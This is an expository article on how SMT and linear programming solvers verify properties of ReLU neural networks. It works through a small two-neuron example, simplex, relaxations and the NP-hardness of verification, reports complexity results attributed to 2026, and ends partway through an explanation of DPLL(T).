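# SMT solvers and linear programming solvers as tools for checking properties of neural networks

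## The question put to both kinds of solver

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some range, or finding an input on which it does not. Much of the work relies on two families of general-purpose software. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers decide whether a logical formula about numbers and other data has a solution. Linear programming (LP) solvers find the best value of a linear quantity under linear constraints, and mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solvers do the same when some of the variables must be whole numbers. Neither family was designed for neural networks, but both can be applied to them because a claim about all inputs can always be restated as the question of whether any input violates it.

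### Networks and their properties

The networks are feed-forward, meaning that values pass in one direction through layers of neurons, from an input layer through one or more hidden layers to an output layer. A hidden neuron multiplies each value from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total, z, through an activation function. Most verification work concerns the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs max(0, z). A ReLU is therefore linear in each of two phases, active when it outputs z and inactive when it outputs 0. Training sets the weights before verification begins, so the network being verified is a fixed function from one list of real numbers to another. Albarghouthi (2021) points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that the network's graph contains no loops, whereas in an ordinary program the number of times a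 loop runs may depend on the input in complicated ways.

Albarghouthi rules out proving that an image classifier is fully correct, because nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat. Narrower requirements can be stated mathematically. One is safety, which means never reaching a bad state. For example, a collision-avoidance network should turn its own aircraft right if another approaches from the left. The most studied requirement is robustness, which means that a small change to an input should not change the network's answer. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) defines robustness exactly, using a training example **a** and a small number ε. Throughout the region of inputs whose coordinates each differ from those of **a** by at most ε, the network's score for the correct label must exceed its score for every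 other label.

A property combines a region of inputs with a requirement on the outputs. In *Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues (2018) write the general form as an implication: for every x and y, if x meets the precondition and y is the network's output on x, then y meets the postcondition. They also list other kinds of questions, such as whether two networks give the same outputs, but found that most of the literature kept to this form.

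Running the network on samples cannot prove a property of this form, because even a tiny region contains infinitely many inputs. Bunel and colleagues insist that a verifier must prove that no counterexample can exist, which a search does not do merely by failing to find one.

### From the property to the query

The standard way to get such a proof is to negate the property. Keep the condition on the inputs, keep the description of the network, and replace the requirement on the outputs by its opposite. The resulting set of constraints is the query. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019) defines it as a triple of a network N, a condition P on the input and a condition Q on the output, where Q holds the negation of what one hopes is true. Two answers are possible:

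- Some assignment of values to the variables meets all the constraints. The query is satisfiable (SAT), and the assignment, called a witness, contains an input that breaks the property.
- No assignment meets them all. The query is unsatisfiable (UNSAT), and the property holds on the whole region.

*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) still uses the same triple and interprets the answers in the same way. The underlying logic is older than either paper and does not depend on neural networks. A formula is valid in a theory exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable in that theory. Barrett, Fontaine and Tinelli (2026) make this point in *The SMT-LIB Standard* to explain why a standard for satisfiability solvers can also serve people who want proofs.

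*Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning* (2023) gives a small example of this negation. The property to check is that a toy network's output is strictly below 25 whenever both inputs are non-negative. The query keeps the two input conditions but negates the output condition, requiring an output of at least 25. A sound verifier returns SAT and can return the input (0, 4), for which the output is 28. Running the network once on that input confirms that the property is false.

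When a solver answers "SAT", it has found a counterexample, so the property is false. "SAT" also names the older problem of deciding whether a formula built only from true/false variables can be true, and a program for that problem is called a SAT solver. People in optimisation say "feasible" where logicians say "satisfiable". *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023), which presents a verifier built on SAT-solving techniques, states in a footnote that the two words are interchangeable.

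### A network small enough to check by hand

Two inputs and two ReLUs are enough to show the whole pattern. Let x1 and x2 each range over the interval [−1, 1], and let

N(x1, x2) = ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2), where z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2.

Call the output y, and suppose that the desired property is that y is always below 2.5. Writing a1 and a2 for the outputs of the two ReLUs, the query is:

- −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1 (the input region)
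- z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2 (the weighted sums)
- a1 = max(0, z1) and a2 = max(0, z2) (the activations)
- y = a1 + a2 (the output)
- y ≥ 2.5 (the negated property)

z1 and z2 each range from −2 to 2. A ReLU is called unstable when its input bounds don't determine its phase, as is the case for both ReLUs here. Their phases can combine in only four ways, and within each combination y is a linear function of the inputs.

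| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Inputs for which this holds | y | Greatest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | 2·x1 | 2, wherever x1 = 1 |
| active | inactive | x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | 2, at (1, 1) |
| inactive | active | x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | x1 − x2 | 2, at (1, −1) |
| inactive | inactive | x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four rows cover the whole square, and y never exceeds 2 in any of them, so the query y ≥ 2.5 is UNSAT and the property holds.

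Weakening the last constraint to y ≥ 1.5 gives the query for the property "y is always below 1.5". This query is SAT, and the input (1, 0) is a witness, because both weighted sums equal 1 there and so y is 2.

The first query in the table is a yes-or-no question, and it is answered by optimisation, by finding the maximum of y and comparing it with 2.5. Bunel and colleagues generalise this method. They append a layer to the network so that the property becomes "the output is positive", and then minimise that output over the input region. If the minimum is positive, the property is true, and the size of the minimum is the margin by which it holds. If the minimum is zero or less, the input that attains it is a counterexample. Verification therefore needs only the sign of the minimum, not its exact value. For the property "y is always below 2.5", the new output is 2.5 − y and its minimum is 0.5,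 so the property holds by a margin of 0.5. Requirements that join several inequalities by "and" or "or" can be handled the same way by adding layers that compute the necessary maxima.

### Sound and complete

The two queries also show why some methods that need little computation, such as random sampling, are not enough. About 14% of the square's area gives y ≥ 1.5, so inputs drawn at random from the square should include a witness for the second query within a few dozen draws. No number of draws can settle the first query, because each returns a value of 2 or less, which does not rule out an untested input that returns 2.6.

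Bounding each neuron separately fails in the opposite direction. Each weighted sum is at most 2, so each ReLU outputs at most 2, and y is at most 4. These bounds are correct and would prove the property "y is always below 4.5" with very little computation. They cannot prove "y is always below 2.5", which is also true, because they ignore that the two sums never reach 2 on the same input. The sum z1 equals 2 only at the input (1, 1), and z2 equals 2 only at (1, −1).

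A method is sound if it never gives a wrong verdict, and complete if it always reaches a verdict given enough time. A complete solver can still run past any deadline its user is willing to set. Sampling that reports only witnesses it has checked, and otherwise returns "unknown", is sound but incomplete, as is the neuron-by-neuron bound. Usage varies, however. Bunel and colleagues call methods that can only refute properties "unsound" and methods that can only prove them "incomplete". On either usage, a complete method settles both of the queries above. Albarghouthi notes that the literature often uses the term "complete verification" for techniques like those considered here, which write the network as a system of constraints and solve it.

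### Where linear programming came from

The "programming" in linear programming refers to planning, not writing code. In American military usage of the 1940s, a program was a plan or schedule for training, supply and the deployment of units. In 1946 the mathematician George Dantzig was advising the comptroller of the US Air Force, and colleagues challenged him to mechanise this planning, which then meant using analogue devices and punched cards. In *Reminiscences About the Origins of Linear Programming*, Dantzig (1981) recalled how he modelled the relations between military activities and the items they consume and produce. His first model had no objective function, the quantity to be maximised or minimised. Practical planners had no way to use one and instead relied on ground rules issued by those in authority to choose among an astronomical number of workable plans.

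Dantzig illustrated that number with the task of assigning 70 men to 70 jobs. There are 70! possible assignments, which is more than 10^100. By his reckoning, an Earth covered in computers that had each examined a billion assignments a second since the Big Bang would not have checked them all. By the middle of 1947 he had decided to make the objective explicit, and that summer he proposed the simplex method, which made solutions practical. Leonid Kantorovich, one of the forerunners, had made an extensive proposal in the Soviet Union in 1939, but the authorities there neglected it, and it became known in the West only some twenty years later.

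*George B. Dantzig* (Cottle, 2024) gives a linear program as the problem of minimising cx subject to Ax = b and x ≥ 0, where x is a list of real-valued variables, c and b are lists of given numbers, and A is a table of given numbers. All of the constraints must hold at once. Without the objective, the problem is to decide whether any x meets the constraints. Dantzig's first model had this form, and so does a verification query.

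When Dantzig presented linear programming to a meeting of economists and statisticians in Wisconsin in 1948, the statistician Harold Hotelling objected that the world is non-linear. John von Neumann answered on Dantzig's behalf that people should use the method only if their application satisfies its axioms. Linear programming spread into production planning, scheduling and transport, and became a foundation of operations research, the mathematical study of how to run large organisations. Work on integer programming, which requires variables to take whole-number values, followed from 1958. A ReLU network comes very close to satisfying the axioms of linear programming, but every neuron violates them.

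### Where SMT came from

SMT descends from automated deduction, the attempt to make computers prove theorems. A general theorem prover allows the symbols in a formula to mean anything consistent with the given axioms, which is too permissive for many purposes. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (Barrett, Sebastiani and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "x < y, and it is not the case that x < y + 0". No numbers make this true in ordinary arithmetic. If "<", "+" and "0" may stand for any relation, operation and object, the formula has solutions, but none of them are useful. An SMT solver fixes the meaning of such symbols with a background theory, such as linear arithmetic over the real numbers, and uses methods specialised for that theory.

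SMT solving has its roots in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when Greg Nelson and Derek Oppen, Robert Shostak, and Robert Boyer and J Moore brought decision procedures for particular theories into program verification. SAT solvers then became dramatically faster, and from the late 1990s several groups independently began combining them with the older procedures. Barrett, Ranise and colleagues (2010), in an award talk on the history of the field's benchmark library, date the name "SMT" to 2002.

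Model checking began separately in 1981, with independent papers by Edmund Clarke and E. Allen Emerson in the United States and Joseph Sifakis in France. Clarke's *Model Checking* describes it as an automatic technique for verifying state-transition systems that have finitely many states or a finite abstraction. The model checker takes a design, such as one for a circuit, and a requirement on its behavior over time. If the design fails the requirement, the method finds an execution that shows where the problem lies, according to Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis in *Model Checking*.

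SMT solvers entered model checking as engines for its inner steps. The plainest case is bounded model checking, which looks for a violation within a fixed number of steps. Barrett and Tinelli, in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, a chapter written for readers in model checking, set out the formula. It asserts that s0 is an initial state, that the system can pass from s0 to s1, from s1 to s2 and so on up to si, and that si violates the required condition P:

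I(s0) ∧ T(s0, s1) ∧ … ∧ T(s(i−1), si) ∧ ¬P(si)

If an SMT solver finds the formula satisfiable, the solution gives a failing execution step by step. If the formula is unsatisfiable, no violation occurs at step i, and the model checker can try a larger i. A query about a neural network also combines a description of the system with the negation of what it should do. It has no chain of transitions, because a feed-forward network computes its output in a single pass.

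As this history shows, model checking uses SMT solvers but did not create them, so the common shorthand that assigns SMT solvers to model checking and LP solvers to optimisation is reasonable only for LP solvers. *The SMT-LIB Standard* describes the traditional use of SMT as deductive software verification, in which a tool derives logical conditions from a program and a solver proves them. It mentions model checking as one further application, alongside planning and automated test generation. Barrett and Tinelli's list of uses also includes scheduling and optimisation. The algorithms overlap too. In the blog post *Using the simplex algorithm for SMT solving* (2017), a newcomer to network verification describes being surprised to learn that many leading SMT solvers run the simplex algorithm internally. The two communities differ more in what they need from a solver than in the mathematics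 it uses.

### Why both are candidates

Both kinds of solver are useful here because most of a network is linear. Kuper, Katz and colleagues (2018) observe in *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* that a network without its activation functions is a conjunction of linear constraints over real numbers, which standard LP algorithms handle directly. In the query above, every line except the one for the activations is a linear constraint. Each ReLU requires that either z ≥ 0 and a = z, or z ≤ 0 and a = 0. Linear programming cannot express this choice. A SAT solver can, but it cannot do arithmetic, so an SMT solver combines a SAT solver with a procedure for linear arithmetic. MILP stays within optimisation and represents each choice by a variable that must equal 0 or 1. Both methods still have to deal with the choices. Two unstable ReLUs produced a table of four rows;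 300 of them could produce 2^300 rows, which is more than 10^90, and the problem is NP-hard in the worst case. A solver that checked every row would face the same difficulty as Dantzig's planner with 70 men to place.

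## What linear programming can and cannot decide about a network

A linear program can also be written as "maximise cx subject to Ax ≤ b", where each row of A and the matching entry of b give one linear inequality. The optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts, in *Principles for Teaching Linear Programming*, calls this the only form worth writing down. It also covers programs with equations, because an equation is a pair of inequalities, and minimisation problems, because minimising a quantity means maximising its negative.

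To use linear programming on a network, one must first remove the choice between each ReLU's two phases, either by fixing the phase or by replacing the ReLU with looser linear constraints. Both approaches require solving systems of linear constraints, and the classic way to do this is Dantzig's simplex method.

### How simplex searches

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extends simplex to handle ReLUs directly, and begins by describing the ordinary method. Each variable has a lower and an upper bound, either of which may be missing. At any moment, some variables are basic and the rest are non-basic, and a set of equations called the tableau expresses each basic variable as a linear combination of the non-basic ones. The method also keeps a current value for every variable. These values always satisfy the equations but may violate the bounds, and the search repairs the violations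 one at a time.

When a non-basic variable is outside its bounds, simplex changes its value and recomputes the basic variables from the equations. It cannot change a basic variable directly, because an equation determines that variable's value. Instead, it picks a non-basic variable in that equation that can move in a helpful direction without crossing its own bound, and then pivots, swapping the roles of the two variables. To pivot, it solves the equation for the non-basic variable and substitutes the result into all the other equations. Simplex can then set the formerly basic variable to a value within its bounds. This may push other variables out of bounds, and later steps have to correct those.

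The search ends when every variable lies within its bounds, and the current values are then a solution. It also ends when some basic variable is out of bounds and no non-basic variable in its equation can be changed to bring it back toward its bounds, which means the constraints have no solution.

If both ReLUs in the running example are active, then a1 = z1 and a2 = z2, so y = 2·x1. Each input must lie between −1 and 1, z1 and z2 must be at least 0, and the query adds the constraint y ≥ 2.5.

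| Stage | Tableau | Current values | Violated bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | z1 = x1 + x2, z2 = x1 − x2, y = 2·x1 | all 0 | y ≥ 2.5 |
| After swapping y with x1 and raising y to 2.5 | x1 = ½·y, z1 = ½·y + x2, z2 = ½·y − x2 | y = 2.5, x2 = 0, x1 = z1 = z2 = 1.25 | x1 ≤ 1 |

Initially, y is below its lower bound of 2.5. Its equation contains x1, which can rise from 0 to 1, so simplex swaps the two variables and sets y to 2.5. This raises x1 to 1.25, above its upper bound of 1. Since x2 does not occur in the equation for x1, x1 can only be lowered by lowering y, which is already at its lower bound. The answer is therefore UNSAT. If the constraint is y ≥ 1.5 instead of y ≥ 2.5, the same swap gives y = 1.5 and x1 = z1 = z2 = 0.75. Every bound then holds, and the input (0.75, 0) is a witness.

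The table traces phase one of simplex, which searches for any point that meets all the constraints. Phase two starts from such a point and optimises. A geometric picture explains phase two better than a tableau does, and Huiberts bans tableaux from the classroom altogether, believing that nobody has ever learned anything from one. The inputs for which both ReLUs are active form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). Phase two moves along the edges from corner to corner, as long as a neighbouring corner has a better value. From (0, 0), where y is 0, one step leads to (1, 1), where y is 2. The remaining corner is no better, so 2 is the maximum.

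Katz and colleagues point out that a satisfiability question needs only phase one. Phase two finds the maximum of y, which gives the margin by which a property holds. Careless choices of which variables to swap can make simplex repeat the same steps forever, but known selection rules guarantee that it stops. The choice also greatly affects speed. Interior-point methods, the main alternative to simplex, approach the optimum through the inside of the region instead of along its edges.

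### Farkas's lemma

When simplex returns UNSAT, a short proof is available. Farkas's lemma states that a system Ax ≤ b has no solution exactly when there are non-negative multipliers, one per inequality, for which the multiplied inequalities add up to the contradiction "0 ≤ a negative number". Such multipliers rule out a solution because inequalities remain true when multiplied by non-negative numbers and added together, so any solution would also have to satisfy the contradiction. The less obvious part of the lemma is that every infeasible system of linear inequalities has such multipliers.

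For the example with both ReLUs active, y = 2·x1 turns the requirement y ≥ 2.5 into −2·x1 ≤ −2.5. Then:

- −2·x1 ≤ −2.5, taken once
- x1 ≤ 1, taken twice, which gives 2·x1 ≤ 2
- the sum: 0 ≤ −0.5

The multipliers can be read off the equation on which simplex got stuck, x1 = ½·y, which gives a multiplier of two for the bound on x1 and one for the bound on y. Anyone can check the resulting sum without knowing how the solver found it. However, the lemma holds for conjunctions of linear constraints, so it does not apply directly to a query with unstable ReLUs.

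### One piece of the network, exactly

Once every ReLU has a fixed phase, all the remaining constraints are linear, so the query is a linear program. Ehlers (2017) uses this reduction in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* to test a complete choice of phases. The resulting program describes the network exactly, but only on the part of the input region where those phases occur.

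Katz and colleagues describe a 2016 method by Osbert Bastani and colleagues that considers only small input regions in which every ReLU stays in one phase. This restriction makes the problem convex, but the method verifies only an approximation of the desired property.

A SAT answer for one piece settles the whole query, because the witness is a real input on which the network produces the forbidden output. An UNSAT answer shows only that no input in that piece does so. In the running example with y ≥ 1.5, the program for the piece with both ReLUs inactive is UNSAT, since y is 0 there, but the input (1, 0), in another part of the square, violates the property.

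Rounding errors aside, solving one linear program for each linear piece of the network would give a sound and complete verifier. Katz and colleagues use this strategy, splitting on every ReLU and then running simplex on each case, to prove that their method can always produce an answer. The strategy is impractical for large networks because n ReLUs have 2^n combinations of phases.

Many of those combinations never occur. In a network with one hidden layer, the inputs at which a neuron's weighted sum is 0 form a flat boundary, and n such boundaries can cut a d-dimensional input space into at most about n^d pieces. For deeper networks, *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound of order n^((ℓ−1)d), where ℓ − 1 is the number of hidden layers, n is the largest number of neurons in any of them, and d is the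 number of inputs.

The collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues verified have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs each. The first layer's 50 boundaries divide the five-dimensional input space into at most 2.4 million pieces, far fewer than the 2^50 (about 10^15) combinations of phases. Each later layer can cut every existing piece into up to 2.4 million pieces, so the full network has at most about 10^38. That is far fewer than the 10^90 combinations that 300 ReLUs allow in principle, but still too many to check one by one.

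### All pieces at once, loosely

The other route keeps the whole input region and gives up exactness. A relaxation is an easier problem that admits every solution of the original and possibly others. Suppose that the weighted sum z of an unstable ReLU lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. Ehlers replaces the equation a = max(0, z) by three linear constraints:

- a ≥ 0
- a ≥ z
- a ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

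The last of these is the line from (l, 0) to (u, u). Together the three constraints confine the pair (z, a) to a triangle, so they are usually called the triangle relaxation. The graph of the ReLU between l and u forms two sides of this triangle. No smaller convex region contains the whole graph, so linear constraints on a single neuron cannot be tighter.

In the running example, both weighted sums range from −2 to 2, so the third constraint becomes a ≤ z/2 + 1. Summing this constraint over the two ReLUs gives y ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 2. Since z1 + z2 = 2·x1, this simplifies to y ≤ x1 + 2, and so y ≤ 3. The linear program reaches this value at the input (1, 0) by setting a1 and a2 to 1.5, although the real ReLUs both output 1 there. The bound of 3 is tighter than the 4 obtained by bounding each neuron separately, and it is enough to prove that y is always below 3.5. The true maximum is 2, so no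 input satisfies the query y ≥ 2.5, but this relaxation cannot prove that because it allows y to reach 3.

If the relaxed problem has no solution, neither does the original query, so an UNSAT answer rules out every input the query covers. A SAT answer yields only a candidate, and running the network on it shows whether it solves the original query. Here the network outputs 2 on (1, 0), so the candidate does not solve it.

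Ehlers also showed how to tighten the relaxation by adding the query to the linear program and then minimising and maximising each variable in turn. The new bounds l and u give narrower triangles, and one can repeat the process. On the running example, one round is enough for the query y ≥ 2.5. Any solution of the relaxed query must satisfy x1 + 2 ≥ 2.5, so x1 is at least 0.5, and because x2 is at least −1, z1 is at least −0.5. By symmetry, the same holds for z2. With l = −0.5 and u = 2, the third constraint tightens to a ≤ 0.8·z + 0.4. The sum for the two ReLUs is now at most 1.6·x1 + 0.8, and hence at most 2.4. This contradicts y ≥ 2.5, which proves the property with a handful of small linear programs and without fixing any phase.

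A threshold closer to the true maximum, such as y ≥ 2.1, needs more rounds, in this case four. Tightening the bounds helps in this network only when the query is included among the constraints. Without the query, it would not help, because −2 and 2 are already the exact bounds on z1 and z2, and the looseness comes from treating each ReLU separately.

Hadi Salman and colleagues called this limit a "convex relaxation barrier" in a 2019 paper. They unified the existing verifiers based on linear relaxations in one framework, in which each neuron has its own convex constraints. They then spent more than 22 CPU-years solving the tightest relaxation in that framework exactly for image classifiers. Even the exact solutions did little to narrow the gap between the robustness that such verifiers could prove and the robustness that attacks had not disproved. The experiments covered only particular networks,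 but they suggest that better algorithms for solving the same relaxation would not close the gap.

One way past the barrier is to constrain several neurons jointly. In the running example, the inequality a1 + a2 ≤ x1 + 1 holds for every input in the square. (Checking the four corners is enough, since y is a convex function of the inputs here.) The triangles do not imply this inequality, and adding it to the relaxation lowers the maximum of y from 3 to 2, the exact answer. Froese and colleagues list multi-neuron methods and cutting planes, which add inequalities of this sort, among the heuristics now in use. Finding the right inequalities is difficult in a network with hundreds of neurons, and there are strong reasons to think that no quick method will always succeed.

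### Why one linear program is not expected to suffice

A linear program cannot, in general, have exactly the same solutions as a ReLU query. If two points satisfy a set of linear constraints, so does their midpoint. In the running example, the inputs (0, 1) and (0, −1) both give y = 1 and so satisfy the query y ≥ 0.9, but their midpoint, (0, 0), gives y = 0 and does not satisfy it.

A linear program might still always give the right yes or no, even if its solutions differ from those of the original query. Computational complexity gives a reason to doubt this. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that can be solved in polynomial time, meaning time at most some fixed power of the size of the input. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" has evidence that can be checked in polynomial time. An NP-complete problem is a hardest member of NP, in the sense that a polynomial-time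 algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in the class. Linear programming is in P and deciding ReLU queries is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for converting every ReLU query into a linear program with the same answer would make P equal NP.

The proof in the appendix to *Reluplex* starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula joins clauses with "and". Each clause joins three literals with "or", and each literal is a true/false variable or its negation. The problem is to decide whether some assignment makes the formula true. Katz and colleagues turn any such formula into a ReLU network and a query designed to be satisfiable exactly when the formula is.

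Give the network one input per variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The negation of x is 1 − x, which is linear. For a clause with literals q1, q2 and q3, a small sub-network, or gadget, computes

1 − max(0, 1 − (q1 + q2 + q3)).

If all three literals are 0, the ReLU outputs 1 and the gadget outputs 0. If at least one literal is 1, the ReLU's input is 0 or negative, so the ReLU outputs 0 and the gadget outputs 1. No linear function can reproduce the ReLU's cut-off at 0, because when two or three literals are 1, their plain sum would be 2 or 3. For the clause "p or q or not r", the expression simplifies to 1 − max(0, r − p − q), which is 0 only when p and q are false and r is true, the one assignment that makes the clause false. A final neuron adds the outputs of all m clause gadgets, and the query requires the total to be m.

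Linear constraints can keep an input between 0 and 1, but they cannot restrict it to the two values 0 and 1, and the construction fails when inputs are fractional. If every input is ½, the three literals of each clause add up to 1.5, so every gadget outputs 1, whatever the formula is.

Katz and colleagues tried to exclude such inputs with an extra gadget for each one, max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε), where ε is a very small number. They required its output to lie between 0 and ε, which was supposed to force x close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, noticed that every x from 0 to 1 passes this test. At x = ½, for example, the output is 0. Their replacement is

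max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½,

which equals 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1. Requiring an output of 0 therefore makes the reduction correct. Katz and colleagues repaired the flaw in a slightly different way in a later version of their paper, and the theorem itself was never in doubt.

Sälzer and Lange also corrected the other half of the proof, which has to show that ReLU queries belong to NP. Katz and colleagues had used the witness input, a list of real numbers, as the evidence for a "yes", but they gave no argument that some witness can always be written with reasonably few digits. Sälzer and Lange use the phases as the evidence instead. Once the phase of each ReLU is given, the query is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. The difficulty therefore lies entirely in finding the right phases. Queries can also be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below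 a fixed limit, because this limits the number of phase combinations too.

If a polynomial-time procedure could turn every ReLU query into one linear program with the same answer, running it on the networks built from 3-SAT formulas would solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, and P would equal NP. The same argument applies to any short sequence of such programs, including Ehlers's rounds of tightening. So if P differs from NP, a polynomial number of these rounds must leave the query undecided for some networks.

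Restricting the networks does not make the problem much easier. Sälzer and Lange show that it stays NP-hard with a single output and one hidden layer of 2n + m ReLUs, for a formula with n variables and m clauses. In a separate construction with more layers, they use only zero, one positive number and one negative number as weights and constants. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) extends the hardness for one hidden layer and one output to every input region that contains an open set. The problem therefore remains hard in the worst case even when the region is a small neighborhood of a training example, as in robustness properties.

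These theorems concern the worst case, and the networks in the proofs are artificial. Hard queries may depend on exact coincidences among the weights, which a little random noise would destroy. Simplex is an encouraging precedent because, although it takes exponentially many steps on some linear programs, its expected running time is polynomial when random noise slightly shifts each number in a program chosen by an adversary. This kind of study, called smoothed analysis, is a leading explanation of why simplex is fast in practice. However, in the abstract of a March 2026 talk, *Analyzing the simplex method by-the-book, or, what theory can learn from practice*, Huiberts still describes the method as much faster than theory can explain.

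*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proves that ReLU queries remain hard when random noise is added to a network's weights. The proof starts from the NP-hard problem of distinguishing formulas in which some assignment makes every clause true from formulas in which no assignment makes more than nine tenths of the clauses true. A network with four ReLUs per clause converts this difference into a gap in the greatest output, and the gap grows in proportion to the number of clauses, m. The noise moves the output by an amount that also grows in proportion to m, but if its standard deviation is 2^−11, that amount is almost always too small to close the gap. The probability that the noise changes the verdict is at most e^(−m/8).

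A verifier that was always right and ran in expected polynomial time on such noisy networks would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for every problem in NP, which most theorists think is impossible. The theorem removes one reason to hope that typical trained networks must be easy to verify, but Soltanalian does not claim that they are hard.

### The results of 2026

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems settled several of the open questions behind this picture. One was how the running time of linear programming depends on the numbers in the problem. Since Leonid Khachiyan's work on the ellipsoid method, an early alternative to simplex, theorists have known that linear programs can be solved in weakly polynomial time. This means that the number of arithmetic operations has a polynomial bound, but the bound grows with the number of digits in A, b and c. A strongly polynomial algorithm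 has a polynomial bound that does not depend on the digits. Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that OpenAI released such an algorithm on 24 November 2026, together with a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture.

The Hirsch conjecture concerns the path that the simplex method takes. The points that satisfy a set of linear constraints form a polyhedron, and its diameter is the smallest number of edges that is enough to get from any corner to any other. In the early days of linear programming, Hirsch asked whether the diameter is always at most n − d for a polyhedron with n faces in d dimensions. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but its diameter exceeded n − d by only five per cent. The polynomial version of the conjecture was that some polynomial in n and d bounds the diameter, and OpenAI's construction shows that none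 does. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that a simplex method that visits only exact corners of the polyhedron therefore cannot run in polynomial time, whatever rule it uses to choose the next corner.

Huiberts sees little practical relevance in this. The smallest polyhedron from the construction has 10^(10^19) dimensions, according to an AI model. More importantly, real simplex codes use tricks such as shifting the bounds or costs slightly, so they do not move between exact corners. Huiberts and co-workers had already proved that simplex methods with shifted bounds run in polynomial time.

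The strongly polynomial algorithm also changes little for network verification. A trained network stores its weights with a small, fixed number of digits, so the number of digits was never the bottleneck. Verification is slow because it can involve solving many linear programs, and solving each one faster does not reduce how many there are.

The other change concerns how bad the worst case has to be. NP-completeness by itself implies only that a polynomial-time algorithm would make P equal to NP. To argue for exponential time, theorists needed a stronger assumption, and since 1999 the usual choice had been the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It states that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on formulas with n variables. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), gives the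 running time of the new algorithm as a polynomial factor times

2^O(n · log log n / √(log n)).

Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reached the same conclusion with an algorithm that also counts the solutions. Both companies supplied proofs for the proof checker Lean.

Since the refutation, nobody can cite the hypothesis as a reason why exact verification of networks must take exponential time. The one-layer construction of Sälzer and Lange needs just 2n + m ReLUs, so a fast enough verifier would have solved 3-SAT faster than the hypothesis allowed. In a version of their paper dated 3 September 2026, weeks before the refutation, Froese and colleagues assumed the hypothesis and concluded that enumerating the pieces of a network one by one is "essentially optimal". That conclusion has lost its support but may still be true, because, as Fortnow stresses, the failure of the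 hypothesis does not make its consequences false.

Other results in the same paper still hold. Froese and colleagues also asked whether an algorithm could run in time equal to some function of the number of inputs d, however fast-growing, times a fixed power of the network's size. Such an algorithm would be useful for networks with only a few inputs. They proved that none exists unless two complexity classes that theorists believe to be different are equal. Neither this proof nor Soltanalian's theorem uses the Exponential Time Hypothesis. NP-completeness is also unaffected, and P versus NP remains open.

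The refutation also does not provide a faster verifier. The new algorithm applies to 3-SAT and its versions with longer clauses. Fortnow points out that it gives nothing new for other NP problems, such as the travelling salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Translating a ReLU query has the same problem, since the formula would need separate true/false variables for the digits of every weighted sum.

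Even for 3-SAT with a million variables, the algorithm may barely improve on trying every assignment. Its exponent is about 0.97·n instead of n, if one takes logarithms to base 2 and sets the constant hidden in the O to 1. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), a later post on Computational Complexity, Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the search method inside today's SAT solvers. That method has no good worst-case guarantee, but people use it because the formulas they meet in practice are seldom the worst. Katz and colleagues found something similar in networks, where many ReLUs never needed a fixed phase during the search, which cut the search space by an order of magnitude or more.

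## How an SMT solver handles the either/or of a ReLU

An SMT solver divides the work on a ReLU query between a SAT solver, which chooses the phases, and a version of simplex, which tests whether any real numbers fit the choices made so far. This arrangement is called DPLL(T). DPLL stands for Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, whose 1961 search procedure underlies today's SAT solvers. T stands for the theory, which here is linear arithmetic over the real numbers. Many authors write CDCL(T) instead, after conflict-driven clause learning, the modern form of the search.

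### How a SAT solver searches

A SAT solver takes a list of clauses and looks for variable values that make them all true. It guesses a value for one variable and then applies unit propagation, the rule that if all but one of the literals in a clause are false, the remaining literal must be true. Each value derived this way can lead to others, and when no more follow, the solver guesses again. It numbers its guesses, and each derived value is assigned the number, or level, of the guess that led to it.

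If propagation makes every literal in some clause false, the solver has reached a conflict and works out which choices caused it. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* gives an example with four clauses:

- not v1, or v2
- not v1, or v3, or v5
- not v2, or v4
- not v3, or not v4

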